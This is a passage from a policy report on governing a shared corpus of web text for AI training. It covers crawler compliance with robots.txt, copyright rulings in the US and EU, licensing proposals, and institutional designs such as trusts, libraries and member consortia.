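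These private schemes have filled some of the gaps that the IETF group left. According to the April 2026 minutes, RSL and Cloudflare's own preference signals both cover a chatbot's use of material it looks up, which is the use the group couldn't agree on. In September 2025 Cloudflare said it would add its signals to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains it manages, allowing search and refusing training. Like the Czech shops' opt-outs, most of these signals reflect a company's default, so they are weak evidence of what the owners want.

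More than 1,500 organisations had endorsed RSL by December 2025, when its first full version came out, but no major AI developer had publicly agreed to pay through it. Publishers have kept organising since then, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that more than 40 new members joined SPUR in October 2026. Most publicly known payments still come from private deals such as Reddit's with Google. A small site can post a price, but it has little way to make a developer choose its pages over free ones.

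### Which crawlers obey

Researchers can test whether crawlers obey a site's rules by changing the rules and observing which crawlers comply. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, studied 130 self-declared bots over 40 days, using logs from their institution's websites. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt. Liu, Luo and colleagues, in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found that most crawlers run by large AI companies respected robots.txt on their test sites, while most crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not.

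The difference arises partly because some companies argue that a fetcher acting for a person is more like a browser than a crawler, and so needn't follow rules for crawlers. Training crawlers matter more for a training corpus, and those run by large companies follow the rules fairly well. But both studies identify most bots by the names they give, so they provide little evidence about bots that hide their identity.

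TollBit, which sells bots paid access to publishers' pages, reports that 30% of AI scrapes ignore robots.txt. TollBit has a commercial interest in a high number, because publishers who believe robots.txt has failed are more likely to buy its service. The figure is also a share of scrapes, not companies, so a few very active bots could account for most of it.

A share like this can rise when compliance improves. Suppose bots make 1,000 scrapes, of which 300 break the rules. If compliant crawlers then make 400 fewer scrapes because they avoid newly closed pages, violations rise from 30% to 50% of the total, even though the noncompliant bots behave as before.

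A low share of requests for robots.txt also doesn't necessarily mean that crawlers are ignoring it. Abu-Fadel cites data from ScalePost, which tracks how AI companies use websites, showing that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per site per day. The robots.txt standard lets a crawler reuse its copy of the file for a day, so a compliant crawler could request the file only a few times and fetch thousands of pages.

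### Catching a breach and responding to it

A site's server log shows when a named crawler has fetched a forbidden page. Compliance with the new token is much harder to monitor, because the token allows a developer to fetch the page but not to train on it. Any breach therefore happens inside the company, where the site's owner can't see it. An owner could plant an unusual sentence on a page and later ask a chatbot to complete it, but a model often won't memorise one sentence, and it could have learned the sentence from a copy elsewhere.

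SPUR has proposed a framework that asks AI companies to record for themselves when they retrieve or cite news articles and when they use them as evidence (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). These records would help publishers charge for AI answers, but they would do little to show what went into a model's training data. Without an outside audit, publishers would also have to trust that the companies' records are accurate.

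Cloudflare has come closest to running a full system of monitoring and sanctions. In August 2025 it set up new websites that no search engine had listed, told all bots to stay out, and then asked Perplexity's AI search engine about the sites, which it described in detail. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, another crawler arrived disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of trusted bots and began blocking the disguised crawler for its customers. When it ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler fetched the instructions to stay out and stopped.

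A penalty across millions of sites is much stronger than anything one owner could impose. Cloudflare can also graduate its response by charging, slowing or blocking a crawler. But the system depends on one company, which detects the breach, chooses the penalty and sells both protection and access. In the natural-resource commons that Cox and colleagues reviewed, monitoring worked best when the monitors answered to the users. Website owners can leave Cloudflare if they dislike how it treats crawlers, but they have no vote on its rules. Perplexity disputed the findings and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another service's traffic for Perplexity's, but there was no neutral body to hear the complaint.

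## What courts and statutes allow

A court could hear a dispute like the one between Cloudflare and Perplexity only if a crawler's operator broke a law or a contract by ignoring robots.txt. In the United States the file has little legal force of its own. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical lock by ignoring robots.txt, because the file is a request to stay out and does not block crawlers.

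Copyright is stronger than an agreement because it also binds people who never accepted one. Botero Arcila points out in *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* that members of the kind of commons Ostrom studied can exclude outsiders. For web text, that power comes largely from copyright. Where the law lets outsiders copy without permission, a community's rules bind only the people who accept them.

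### Fair use and market harm

American judges decide fair use case by case. They weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. In judging purpose, they look especially at whether the copying is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new use.

The last factor causes most of the difficulty in AI cases, because people disagree about what counts as harm. The law firm Baker Botts lists three harms that the publisher Thomson Reuters has claimed: a rival's AI may replace its product, spoil its own plans to train AI on the material, and deprive it of licence fees from AI developers. The licence-fee argument is partly circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its copying wasn't fair use. Still, courts find lost fees more convincing when a working licence market exists. A commons that sold simple,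 affordable training licences could therefore make it harder for developers who train without one to claim fair use.

### Training and how the copies were obtained

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training with books. One of them, William Alsup, found that Anthropic could lawfully train its chatbot on copyrighted books but had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Anthropic and the authors who sued it then settled. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 to payments of about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. Owners had filed claims for 91% of the books.

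The settlement sets no precedent, but it shows how much careless sourcing can cost. The Pile included nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. If they had all qualified for $3,000 each, the total would have been about $590 million, far more than the non-profit that made the dataset could afford. A steward who accepts ready-made collections needs to know where each one came from.

In the other case, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of market harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, since AI could flood the market with competing books, a theory known as market dilution. Alsup had rejected that theory two days earlier. Both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, and neither binds other courts.

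The first appeal decision on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In September 2026 the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania ruled that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose".

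Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Ross's system returned passages from court opinions without writing anything new. The court took care to distinguish the case from generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, nevertheless published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The decision is probably a weak guide for most web text, because a general chatbot doesn't compete with a tractor forum the way Ross competed with Westlaw. It is a better guide for specialist databases, whose owners sell the answers an AI would give.

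A third California judge, Eumi Lee, is considering whether Anthropic could legally train on song lyrics. She seemed open to the company's defence at one hearing in October 2026 (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*) but called its arguments "slippery" at another (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Judges' remarks at hearings don't reliably predict their rulings.

### The New York Times case

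The largest pending decision is in the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, where the parties asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by early December. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Minimum statutory damages are normally $750 per registered work, which would come to $8.1 billion for all of them, although articles published together may count as a single work.

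OpenAI argues that training was transformative and that its models rarely reproduce articles. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. This finding counters the charge that ChatGPT hands out copies, but it is little help in determining whether people read ChatGPT's summary instead of the newspaper, which worries publishers more.

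PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers also deny giving an implied licence. This matters to any steward who treats a missing robots.txt as permission, as the Apertus team did, because that practice depends on something similar. If Stein rejects both fair use and implied permission, an American steward could no longer treat an owner's silence as consent. The losing side will almost certainly appeal.

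### Suing the supplier

The two suits filed against Brave on 2 November 2026 are closer to what a steward might face, because Brave supplies text to AI developers. Stanciuc's *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (2026) reports that Brave sells access to an index of more than 30 billion pages. The complaints name Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and xAI as customers. Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026) notes that none of them is a defendant.

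The publishers of the *Daily News*, *Chicago Tribune* and *Orlando Sentinel* accuse Brave of copying their articles, being responsible for other people's infringement, and bypassing technical protections. They also say Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, so publishers can't block it by name. Brave responds that it does what every search engine does, according to Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026).

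Common Crawl looks more sympathetic because it names its crawler, obeys robots.txt and charges nothing. But it also copies whole pages and passes them to AI developers, which a court could find unlawful despite those practices.

In 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet service providers' liability for their customers' copyright infringement, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026). If lower courts extend that reasoning to datasets, a steward might not be responsible for every model trained on its corpus, but it would still be responsible for its own copying and distribution.

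### Europe's mining exceptions

European Union law has specific rules, unlike American law, which relies on a general defence. A 2019 directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends.

Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works for mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't reserved the right. For public web pages, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable way. Article 3 lets non-profit research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy lawfully accessible works for scientific research, even if the owner has opted out or a contract forbids it. An organisation loses its research status if a company that controls it gets preferential access to the results. A university steward could therefore take money from an AI developer, but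 should be careful about giving the developer both a decisive vote and early releases.

Judges disagree about what "machine-readable" means. A photographer sued LAION for copying his picture while preparing its list of image links. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, and suggested that a plain-English reservation of rights might count as machine-readable because AI can now read it. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025, but thought the reservation hadn't been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The definition matters a great deal for the supply of training data, because restrictive terms of service cover far more text than robots.txt refusals do, though many of those terms aren't about AI.

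The EU's highest court has not yet decided whether mining includes training a large language model. Its first case on generative AI began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. In an opinion given on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, considered the training questions hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He answered them anyway and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training. Szpunar (2026) cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on these questions are provisional. The judges can reject his advice.

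Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that retrieve articles to answer questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would consider whether the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer reuses so much of the article's wording that readers no longer need the original. He would not protect the facts themselves. The Wikimedia Foundation made a similar distinction between training and retrieval in its New York brief.

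### What the AI Act adds

The mining exceptions define what developers may copy, and the EU's AI Act adds a duty to disclose some information about what they copied. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs. Companies whose models were released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

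Under the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A steward could use these summaries to see which developers had trained on its corpus, which no commons of web text has been able to monitor before. The summaries are much less useful to owners of small websites, whose domains will rarely be listed.

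Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have done, though Meta declined. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt, avoid known piracy sites and not bypass paywalls. These promises apply to crawlers that the companies run or commission, but not clearly to pages that a developer downloads in someone else's dataset. The October 2026 opt-out token leaves the same gap. A steward could close it by attaching the owner's current preference to each page in the corpus.

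### Copying, redistributing and deleting

| What the steward does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Copies pages | May be fair use, depending on the purpose and how it got them | Legal for mining unless the owner opted out, and for research even then |
| Gives copies to others | Hard to defend for whole works | Outside both mining exceptions |
| Keeps or deletes copies | A court can order it to destroy infringing copies | Must delete when no longer needed for mining; research bodies can keep secure copies |

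Redistribution is usually the riskiest of the three because a public corpus gives people the articles themselves, while a developer that trains in private can argue that the public sees only new text. Even in the Ross case, the trial judge counted one factor in the start-up's favour because its users never saw the headnotes.

The federal appeals court in New York has reached different results in two cases about copying whole books. Google copied millions of them to build a search tool, and the court found this fair because readers saw only snippets. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which had scanned books and lent out the full copies for free, even though the court accepted that the lending was non-commercial. A non-profit steward of training data therefore shouldn't expect its good intentions to protect it.

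An organisation that makes its corpus public also takes on more legal risk than one that keeps it private, because publishers can search the corpus for their articles before they sue. Common Crawl ended 2024 with about $1.5 million, which would cover minimum statutory damages on only about 2,000 registered works.

A steward could remove much of that risk by leaving out publishers who object. American copyright owners can generally claim the fixed minimum damages only for works they registered in time, which most bloggers and forum members never do, so most of the risk comes from professional publishers. A steward could also accept uploads from contributors instead of crawling. American law protects websites from damages for what their users upload, provided that they remove infringing material promptly after a complaint and meet some other conditions. This protection does not cover pages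 that the steward picks and copies itself.

Housing the corpus in a library or university would reduce the legal risk of copying, because U.S. courts can't award statutory damages against such an institution for making copies it reasonably believed were fair use. This protection doesn't extend to distributing the copies. In Europe, a steward could publish links, as LAION did, or share the text only with a defined group. German law, for example, lets research bodies share mined copies with a limited circle of people for joint research, which suits a commons with a membership list much better than a public download page.

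Under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive, a company may keep copies only for as long as mining requires, so a permanent archive is hard to justify. Research bodies may keep theirs to check results. A steward facing an American lawsuit must preserve evidence, so it can't simply destroy disputed files. It would do better to withdraw them from public access and keep a sealed copy until the case ends. European privacy law can also give people a right to have information about them erased, even if copyright law allows the steward to keep it.

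Deleting data seldom affects models already trained on it. The Anthropic settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained. In November 2025, however, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If higher courts agree, a copyright owner could sue the developer even after the steward has deleted everything. Contracts could require users to delete withdrawn pages before their next training run, but would bind only the people who signed them.

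### How a ruling would change who joins

Suppose a developer can collect and clean its own pages for $2 million, or pay $5 million for an equally good corpus with permission from every owner. If collecting its own data carries a 1% chance of a $500 million judgment, the expected legal cost is $5 million, which brings the total to $7 million and makes the permitted corpus cheaper. A broad fair-use ruling in developers' favor would remove most of that legal cost. The steward would then have to offer $3 million worth of other benefits, such as fresher pages, better labels or warnings about poisoned documents.

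Such a win would also weaken the commons' rules, because developers who didn't need a licence wouldn't be bound by its terms on sharing improvements. Fair use doesn't oblige owners to provide access to their pages, so many would probably restrict their sites further with passwords, paywalls and contracts. A commons could attract these owners by controlling access to new material on their behalf. The steward's legal position would improve less than one might expect, since a ruling that training is fair use wouldn't establish that publishing the training data is fair use too.

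A broad court loss for AI developers would make permission valuable and immediately benefit openly licensed collections. Large publishers might still prefer private deals to a commons. Small developers would suffer most, since at a dollar per document, the web text in Olmo 3's mix would cost about $3.15 billion. The steward might also have to withdraw older releases that it had thought were lawful. Collective licensing would then be the natural way to keep small developers in business, but only if owners accepted a common price, and the owner of any irreplaceable source would have a reason to hold out for more.

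Publishers in Europe already have the right to refuse the use of their work for AI training, but refusing doesn't guarantee payment. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar's opinion assumes publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found. The evidence on blocking supports his doubt, since a publisher that refuses alone may lose readers to its rivals.

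Courts may well allow most training but not piracy, and restrict chatbots that reproduce current articles. Developers would then have less reason to pay for old web pages, and more reason to pay for proof of lawful sourcing and for the right to quote current news. A steward with good records could sell that proof, but it could sell quotation rights only if news publishers joined, and they are the owners most likely to be blocking its crawler.

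## Proposed institutions for a shared corpus, and their trials

Developers will pay for proof of lawful sourcing only if the organisation selling it keeps good records and is likely to survive. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed five main designs for such an organisation. No one has yet used any of them to run a web-scale training corpus that its contributors help to govern, but each resembles an organisation already operating in a field such as speech recordings, library books or medical data.

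| Design | Who owns it | Who decides | Who pays | How contributors leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corpus | A non-profit holds the collection, and authors keep their copyright | The non-profit's board and staff | Donors | Ask for removal from the next release |
| Trust or cooperative | Contributors, or a trustee acting for them | The trustee, or members by vote | Developers | Withdraw from future licences |
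| Collective licence | Authors keep their rights, and there may be no shared corpus | A licensing society or the state | Developers | Leave the society or opt out, if the law allows it |
| Public library | The state or a public institution | Officials and librarians | Taxpayers | Ask for removal, unless the law requires deposit |
| Members' consortium | The consortium holds the collection | A board that members elect | Members | Withdraw from future releases |

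### An open corpus run by a non-profit

Open Future, which wrote the original proposal for the IETF's preference vocabulary, has published the fullest plan for an open corpus. *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) gives six principles. A steward should share as much as it safely can, document the data, respect the choices of the people behind it, protect the commons from one-sided use, maintain quality, and involve the community through a trusted institution.

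Protecting the commons is the hardest of these to put into practice. Wikipedia's licence requires people to share adaptations on the same terms, but Tarkowski and Warso accept that such a duty may not carry over to a trained model. They call for new mechanisms but don't design one. They also say the Allen Institute's Dolma corpus follows commons principles, which is generous, because the institute decides what goes into it and the people who wrote the text have no vote.

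BigScience, a year-long research collaboration that began in 2021, shared more of the decisions among its participants. Volunteers, many of whom spoke the languages in question, chose sources for a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The team then trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. BigScience showed that a large group of volunteers can build a corpus together, but it ended before anyone could tell whether they would maintain one.

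Its successor BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow ran, tested a way for contributors to withdraw their work. Programmers could look up which of their projects were in its code dataset, The Stack, and ask to have them removed. Later versions left those projects out, and the terms of use required everyone to switch to the newest version, though BigCode had to trust users to delete old copies. A web corpus could adopt this arrangement almost unchanged by letting site owners look up their domains.

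An open corpus can leave out hazardous text and publish examples of good conduct as a separate supplement. It would need some form of restricted access to give safety researchers the removed text without giving it to everyone else.

### A trust or cooperative for contributors

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar propose a public data trust that would crawl the web and license the results to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue. The money would help compensate the public for harms from AI, such as lost jobs. Since developers can already crawl the web themselves, the paper also suggests ways to make them use only the trust's data, including technical checks on which data a model was trained on, regulation, and benefits for developers who take part.

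The trust would probably need a law requiring developers to buy its licence. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $100 million a year for a licence priced at 1% of revenue, far more than it would cost to crawl and clean the same pages, so few would buy one voluntarily. A legal requirement would make the scheme much like a tax on AI companies, which may be a good idea but doesn't depend on the trust holding any data.

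Other proposals let contributors choose their own representative. Garrido-Merchán describes a plan by Delacroix and Lawrence for many competing trusts, each with a trustee legally bound to serve its members. Writers who disliked one trust's terms could move to another. In a cooperative, members would also vote on the rules and share any surplus, as in a credit union. Garrido-Merchán expects large cooperatives to struggle to police their members, and to last only if they have access to computing power. Competing trusts would bring back the anticommons problem if several held essential material and each set its own price.

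Small language communities have had some of the best results. In 2018 the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected more than 300 hours of speech from about 2,500 people in ten days, and used it to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It has refused to give the recordings to outside companies, and its licence requires any use to benefit Māori. The contributors already knew the organisation, an advantage that a steward of millions of unrelated websites wouldn't have.

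Mozilla has tried both open and controlled sharing. Its Common Voice project collects donated speech, including almost 4,000 hours in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda, according to Tarkowski and Warso. Mozilla originally let anyone use the recordings for any purpose. In 2025 it launched the Mozilla Data Collective, where people who upload a dataset keep ownership and set the terms, and moved Common Voice there. Communities have proved willing to share data on their own terms through the platform, but it is not yet clear whether developers will pay enough to support them. Mozilla runs the platform itself, whereas the Swiss health-data cooperative MIDATA gives each member a vote.

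A trust that knows its contributors could trace a poisoned document to an account, although an attacker could join under a false name. A more basic safety problem is that the trustee's legal duty is to the people who contribute data, not to people a model might harm. The trust's founding document would have to add a duty to the public.

### Collective licences, by choice or by law

A collective licence gives developers permission to use many owners' work, but someone still has to collect and clean the text. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that producers of information need to bargain together because copying costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the price towards zero. They want coalitions to negotiate over payment, how developers report their use of data, and what developers do with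 their models. Reporting would be especially useful for monitoring compliance.

Competitors who agree on a price may be breaking competition law, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to state which joint ventures are allowed. They also advise producers to withhold their work from developers who haven't paid. Producers who followed this advice couldn't also put it in a free public corpus, so a bargaining coalition and an open corpus would compete for material.

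Voluntary collective licences for some uses of AI already exist. The Copyright Agency (2026), an Australian licensing society, extended its business licence in May 2025 so that companies' staff could put news articles into AI prompts. It also reports that British publishers can now opt in to the first stage of a collective licence for generative AI. The body behind that licence acts for separate societies of authors and publishers, so it has the nested structure that Ostrom described. But employers were already paying for copying, and AI developers may be less willing to pay. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material there in four years.

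Governments can pressure buyers to pay. Under a 2021 Australian law, the government could force Google and Facebook into arbitration over payments for news. The companies signed deals reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year, and the government never had to use its power. In 2024, Facebook's owner Meta said it would not renew its deals. The threat of arbitration led companies to pay, but only while they wanted to keep news on their platforms.

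### What India and Australia have proposed

In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers would be allowed to train on any work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. They would pay a share of the revenue from their models at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and a single organisation would collect and distribute the money.

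Charging a share of revenue would protect small developers from large fixed fees. At a rate of 1%, a start-up earning $1 million would pay $10,000. But a developer would pay the same whether it used one Indian newspaper or all of them, so the collecting organisation could not tell from the payments which sources were valuable and would need another way to divide the money. The requirement for lawful access would also leave paywalled articles closed to anyone without a subscription.

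The proposal has stalled. India's AI and copyright committee had still not prepared a second paper due in February (*Hindustan Times*, "Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months", 2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents rights holders, says India has not moved forward after opposition from the US government, creators and the technology industry.

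Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the Delhi High Court also differed with the committee's paper. The court held that developing language models would become uneconomic if developers needed licences from multiple sources. This is a strong argument against separate licences, but a weaker one against a single payment covering everything.

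Australia ruled out a free exception for AI training in October 2025 and began considering licences instead. Confidential proposals became public in September 2026, and Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. One would let a developer train on any unprotected Australian material after making financial deals with enough rights companies. The other, extended collective licensing, would let licensing societies sell access to a whole field, such as music or text, including work by people who had never joined them. Under both options, creators who wanted to opt out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

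Requiring a minimum number of deals could leave most owners with nothing. If a developer needs ten deals and 100 companies are willing to sign, it can choose the ten cheapest and use the other 90 companies' work without paying. Each company therefore has a reason to undercut the rest, as sellers do in the economic model where one source can replace another. Extended licensing avoids this undercutting by covering a whole field at one price, but it relies on a collecting society to find and pay people who may never have heard of it.

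Many rights holders oppose both options. In a letter to the prime minister, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups object that owners would lose control unless they opted out through burdensome registries or unworkable technical signals. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that the plans would breach Australia's trade and copyright treaties. BSA (2025), the software industry's trade association, considers mandatory licences impractical and prefers voluntary ones alongside an exception for text and data mining.

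By early November 2026, the government had not published a draft law. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that a former head of the competition regulator prefers negotiation or court intervention and warns of a constitutional challenge. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* reports that a parliamentary committee found that creators must keep control of their work. A statutory licence therefore remains untested for AI training in both countries.

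Neither country's proposal deals with hazardous text or poisoning. A licensing society could require its members to confirm that they wrote their work, which would help with provenance, but it would probably never inspect most of the text.

### A public library of training data

A public library could collect material that owners would not give voluntarily. Since 2013, British law has let the British Library and five other libraries copy UK websites without permission, but readers can see most copies only in their reading rooms. Parliament could let researchers train models inside a library under similar limits. The library would also need backup copies elsewhere, since a ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 took the UK's web archive offline for more than a year.

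Publicly funded projects have produced corpora large enough to train modern models. HPLT, a project of European universities and companies with EU funding, released about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages in 2025, five times the size of Olmo 3's training mix. It took the pages from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, so it didn't test whether a public body could gather them itself. Another EU-funded project, OpenWebSearch.eu, received €8.5 million to build a European web index with its own crawler and opened a pilot version in June 2025. Both projects had fixed-term grants, which are poorly suited to funding ongoing work.

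The public usually has little direct say in projects like these. Garrido-Merchán finds that in two publicly funded computing programmes, the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC, officials rather than the researchers who use the machines decide who gets access. A data library would probably work the same way unless its founding law gave contributors and users seats on its board.

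Governments vet people who work with dangerous pathogens, and a public library could plausibly vet people who want to read dangerous text. But a government may also want to remove evidence of its own wrongdoing, so it would be safer for an independent board to control the filters and for another institution to keep a sealed copy of the text they remove.

### A members' consortium with tiered access

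A consortium could publish ordinary text for everyone, give members extra services, and let only vetted users work with hazardous or sensitive material. HathiTrust, which American university libraries founded in 2008, already works much like this. It holds more than 18 million digitised volumes. Anyone can read many of its out-of-copyright books. Researchers can analyse copyrighted books by computer in a secure system, but can export only their results.

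Member libraries elect most of HathiTrust's board. They all share the cost of out-of-copyright books, but only libraries that own a printed copy of a copyrighted book pay for that book. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that HathiTrust's search tool and its copies for people with print disabilities were fair use.

Medical databases give outsiders access to more sensitive material. Finland's health-data authority, Findata, requires researchers to apply for a permit and then work in a secure computing environment. UK Biobank holds health data on half a million volunteers, who can withdraw from further contact, from the collection of new data about them, or from any use of their data in future research. Withdrawal can't undo finished research. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports that a draft government framework would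 create similar secure environments for training AI on sensitive data.

For hazardous biology, a filter would be the most useful thing to take out of a secure environment. A vetted team could train a classifier on the removed documents, test it, and take it out without the documents. Training a full language model there would be much harder, because the consortium would have to provide an enormous computing cluster, and riskier, because the model might memorise the text and reproduce it elsewhere.

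The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child sexual abuse material, already shares a safety tool this way. Its member companies pay according to their size and receive lists of image hashes, like those LAION used to clean its dataset. The system works well because people largely agree on what the lists should contain and because a hash reliably identifies a known image. Dangerous laboratory methods are harder to define, and someone can reword them to avoid a match.

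Asking only for contact details, as LAION does, gives much weaker protection than checking identities and institutions. A consortium that vets its members also has more ways to respond to misuse. It can warn a member, then suspend access to hazardous material, and expel the member only for serious or repeated breaches.

### What would keep members paying

Suppose a corpus costs $10 million a year and 20 members split the cost equally, paying $500,000 each. If the consortium publishes everything free, each member gains by leaving, because it saves the fee and can still download the corpus. The fee for the remaining members rises to about $526,000 when one leaves and to $1 million when ten have left.

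Members will stay only if they get a service that is worth more than the fee and that non-members can't get. That service could be fast, reliable delivery, as Wikimedia Enterprise has shown, or vetted labels.

A service that is worth more to its members than it costs can still fail if every member pays the same fee. Suppose the service costs $10 million, and ten large members value it at $0.9 million each and ten small ones at $0.4 million each, or $13 million altogether. Split equally, the fee is $0.5 million, which is more than the small members will pay, so they leave. The fee then doubles to $1 million, and the large members leave too. Charging large members $0.65 million and small ones $0.35 million would cover the cost, and everyone would gain by staying.

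Public money would also make the consortium more stable. If a grant covered $6 million of the cost, the equal fee would fall to $0.2 million, which even the small members would pay. The grant could fund the free corpus, with fees covering the extra services. A public library and a consortium may therefore work better together than alone.

Selling safety labels poses a moral problem, because developers who can't afford them may build more dangerous models. But serving extra users costs little beyond the work of vetting them. The consortium could give free access to small developers and non-profits that would not have paid anyway, and charge large companies for speed and support.

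### Objections and replies

A large funder could control any of these organisations without extra votes. If one company pays $5 million of a $10 million budget and 19 others split the rest, each of the others pays about $263,000. Their fees would double if the company left, so they may give in to its demands. A limit on any one member's share of the funding would help, as would a reserve large enough to cover a year's costs. Both are much easier to arrange before a large funder joins.

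Open data may also help the largest companies most. In what Tarkowski and Warso call the "Paradox of Open," sharing can spread power, but those with the most resources are often best placed to benefit. Garrido-Merchán argues that sharing one ingredient of AI leaves power concentrated if a few companies control the others. These arguments support combining a corpus with public computing power, as BigScience did, more than they support closing the corpus, which would hurt small developers most. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that the emerging system of paid deals may benefit large developers and rights holders while shutting out everyone else.

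Payments to individual writers would often be tiny. If developers paid a collecting society $200 million a year and it divided the money equally among the 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, each would get about $6. Paying by the page would be worse, because it would reward people for flooding the web with AI text. The same money could give $10,000 each to 20,000 sites that would otherwise close, or fund tools and moderators for communities that many writers use. Either would probably do more for the supply of good text than millions of tiny payments, but most writers would get nothing, and some would reasonably see that as unfair.

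Group decisions can be slow; the IETF spent two years working on two terms. Safety problems sometimes need a response within hours, so members could let staff withdraw a suspicious source immediately, then require an elected panel to confirm or reverse the decision within 30 days. Members could take longer over ordinary rules, such as what counts as good conduct for a model, because rushing them could do more harm than delay.

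### How much has been tried

In the table, "tested" means at least one organisation of that kind has tried the feature with real data, often on a small scale and not always for AI. It doesn't mean the feature would work for a web-scale corpus. "Proposed" means there is a plan but no clear trial, and "unknown" means there is neither.

| Requirement | Open corpus | Trust or cooperative | Collective licence | Public library | Members' consortium |
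|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Proposed | Tested | Tested | Unknown | Tested |
| Those under the rules can help change them | Proposed | Tested | Tested | Unknown | Tested |
| Outside authorities respect the right to make rules | Unknown | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Monitoring | Tested | Proposed | Proposed | Unknown | Tested |
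| Graduated sanctions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Proposed |
| Cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Tested | Unknown | Proposed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nested layers of organisation | Unknown | Proposed | Tested | Tested for computing | Unknown |
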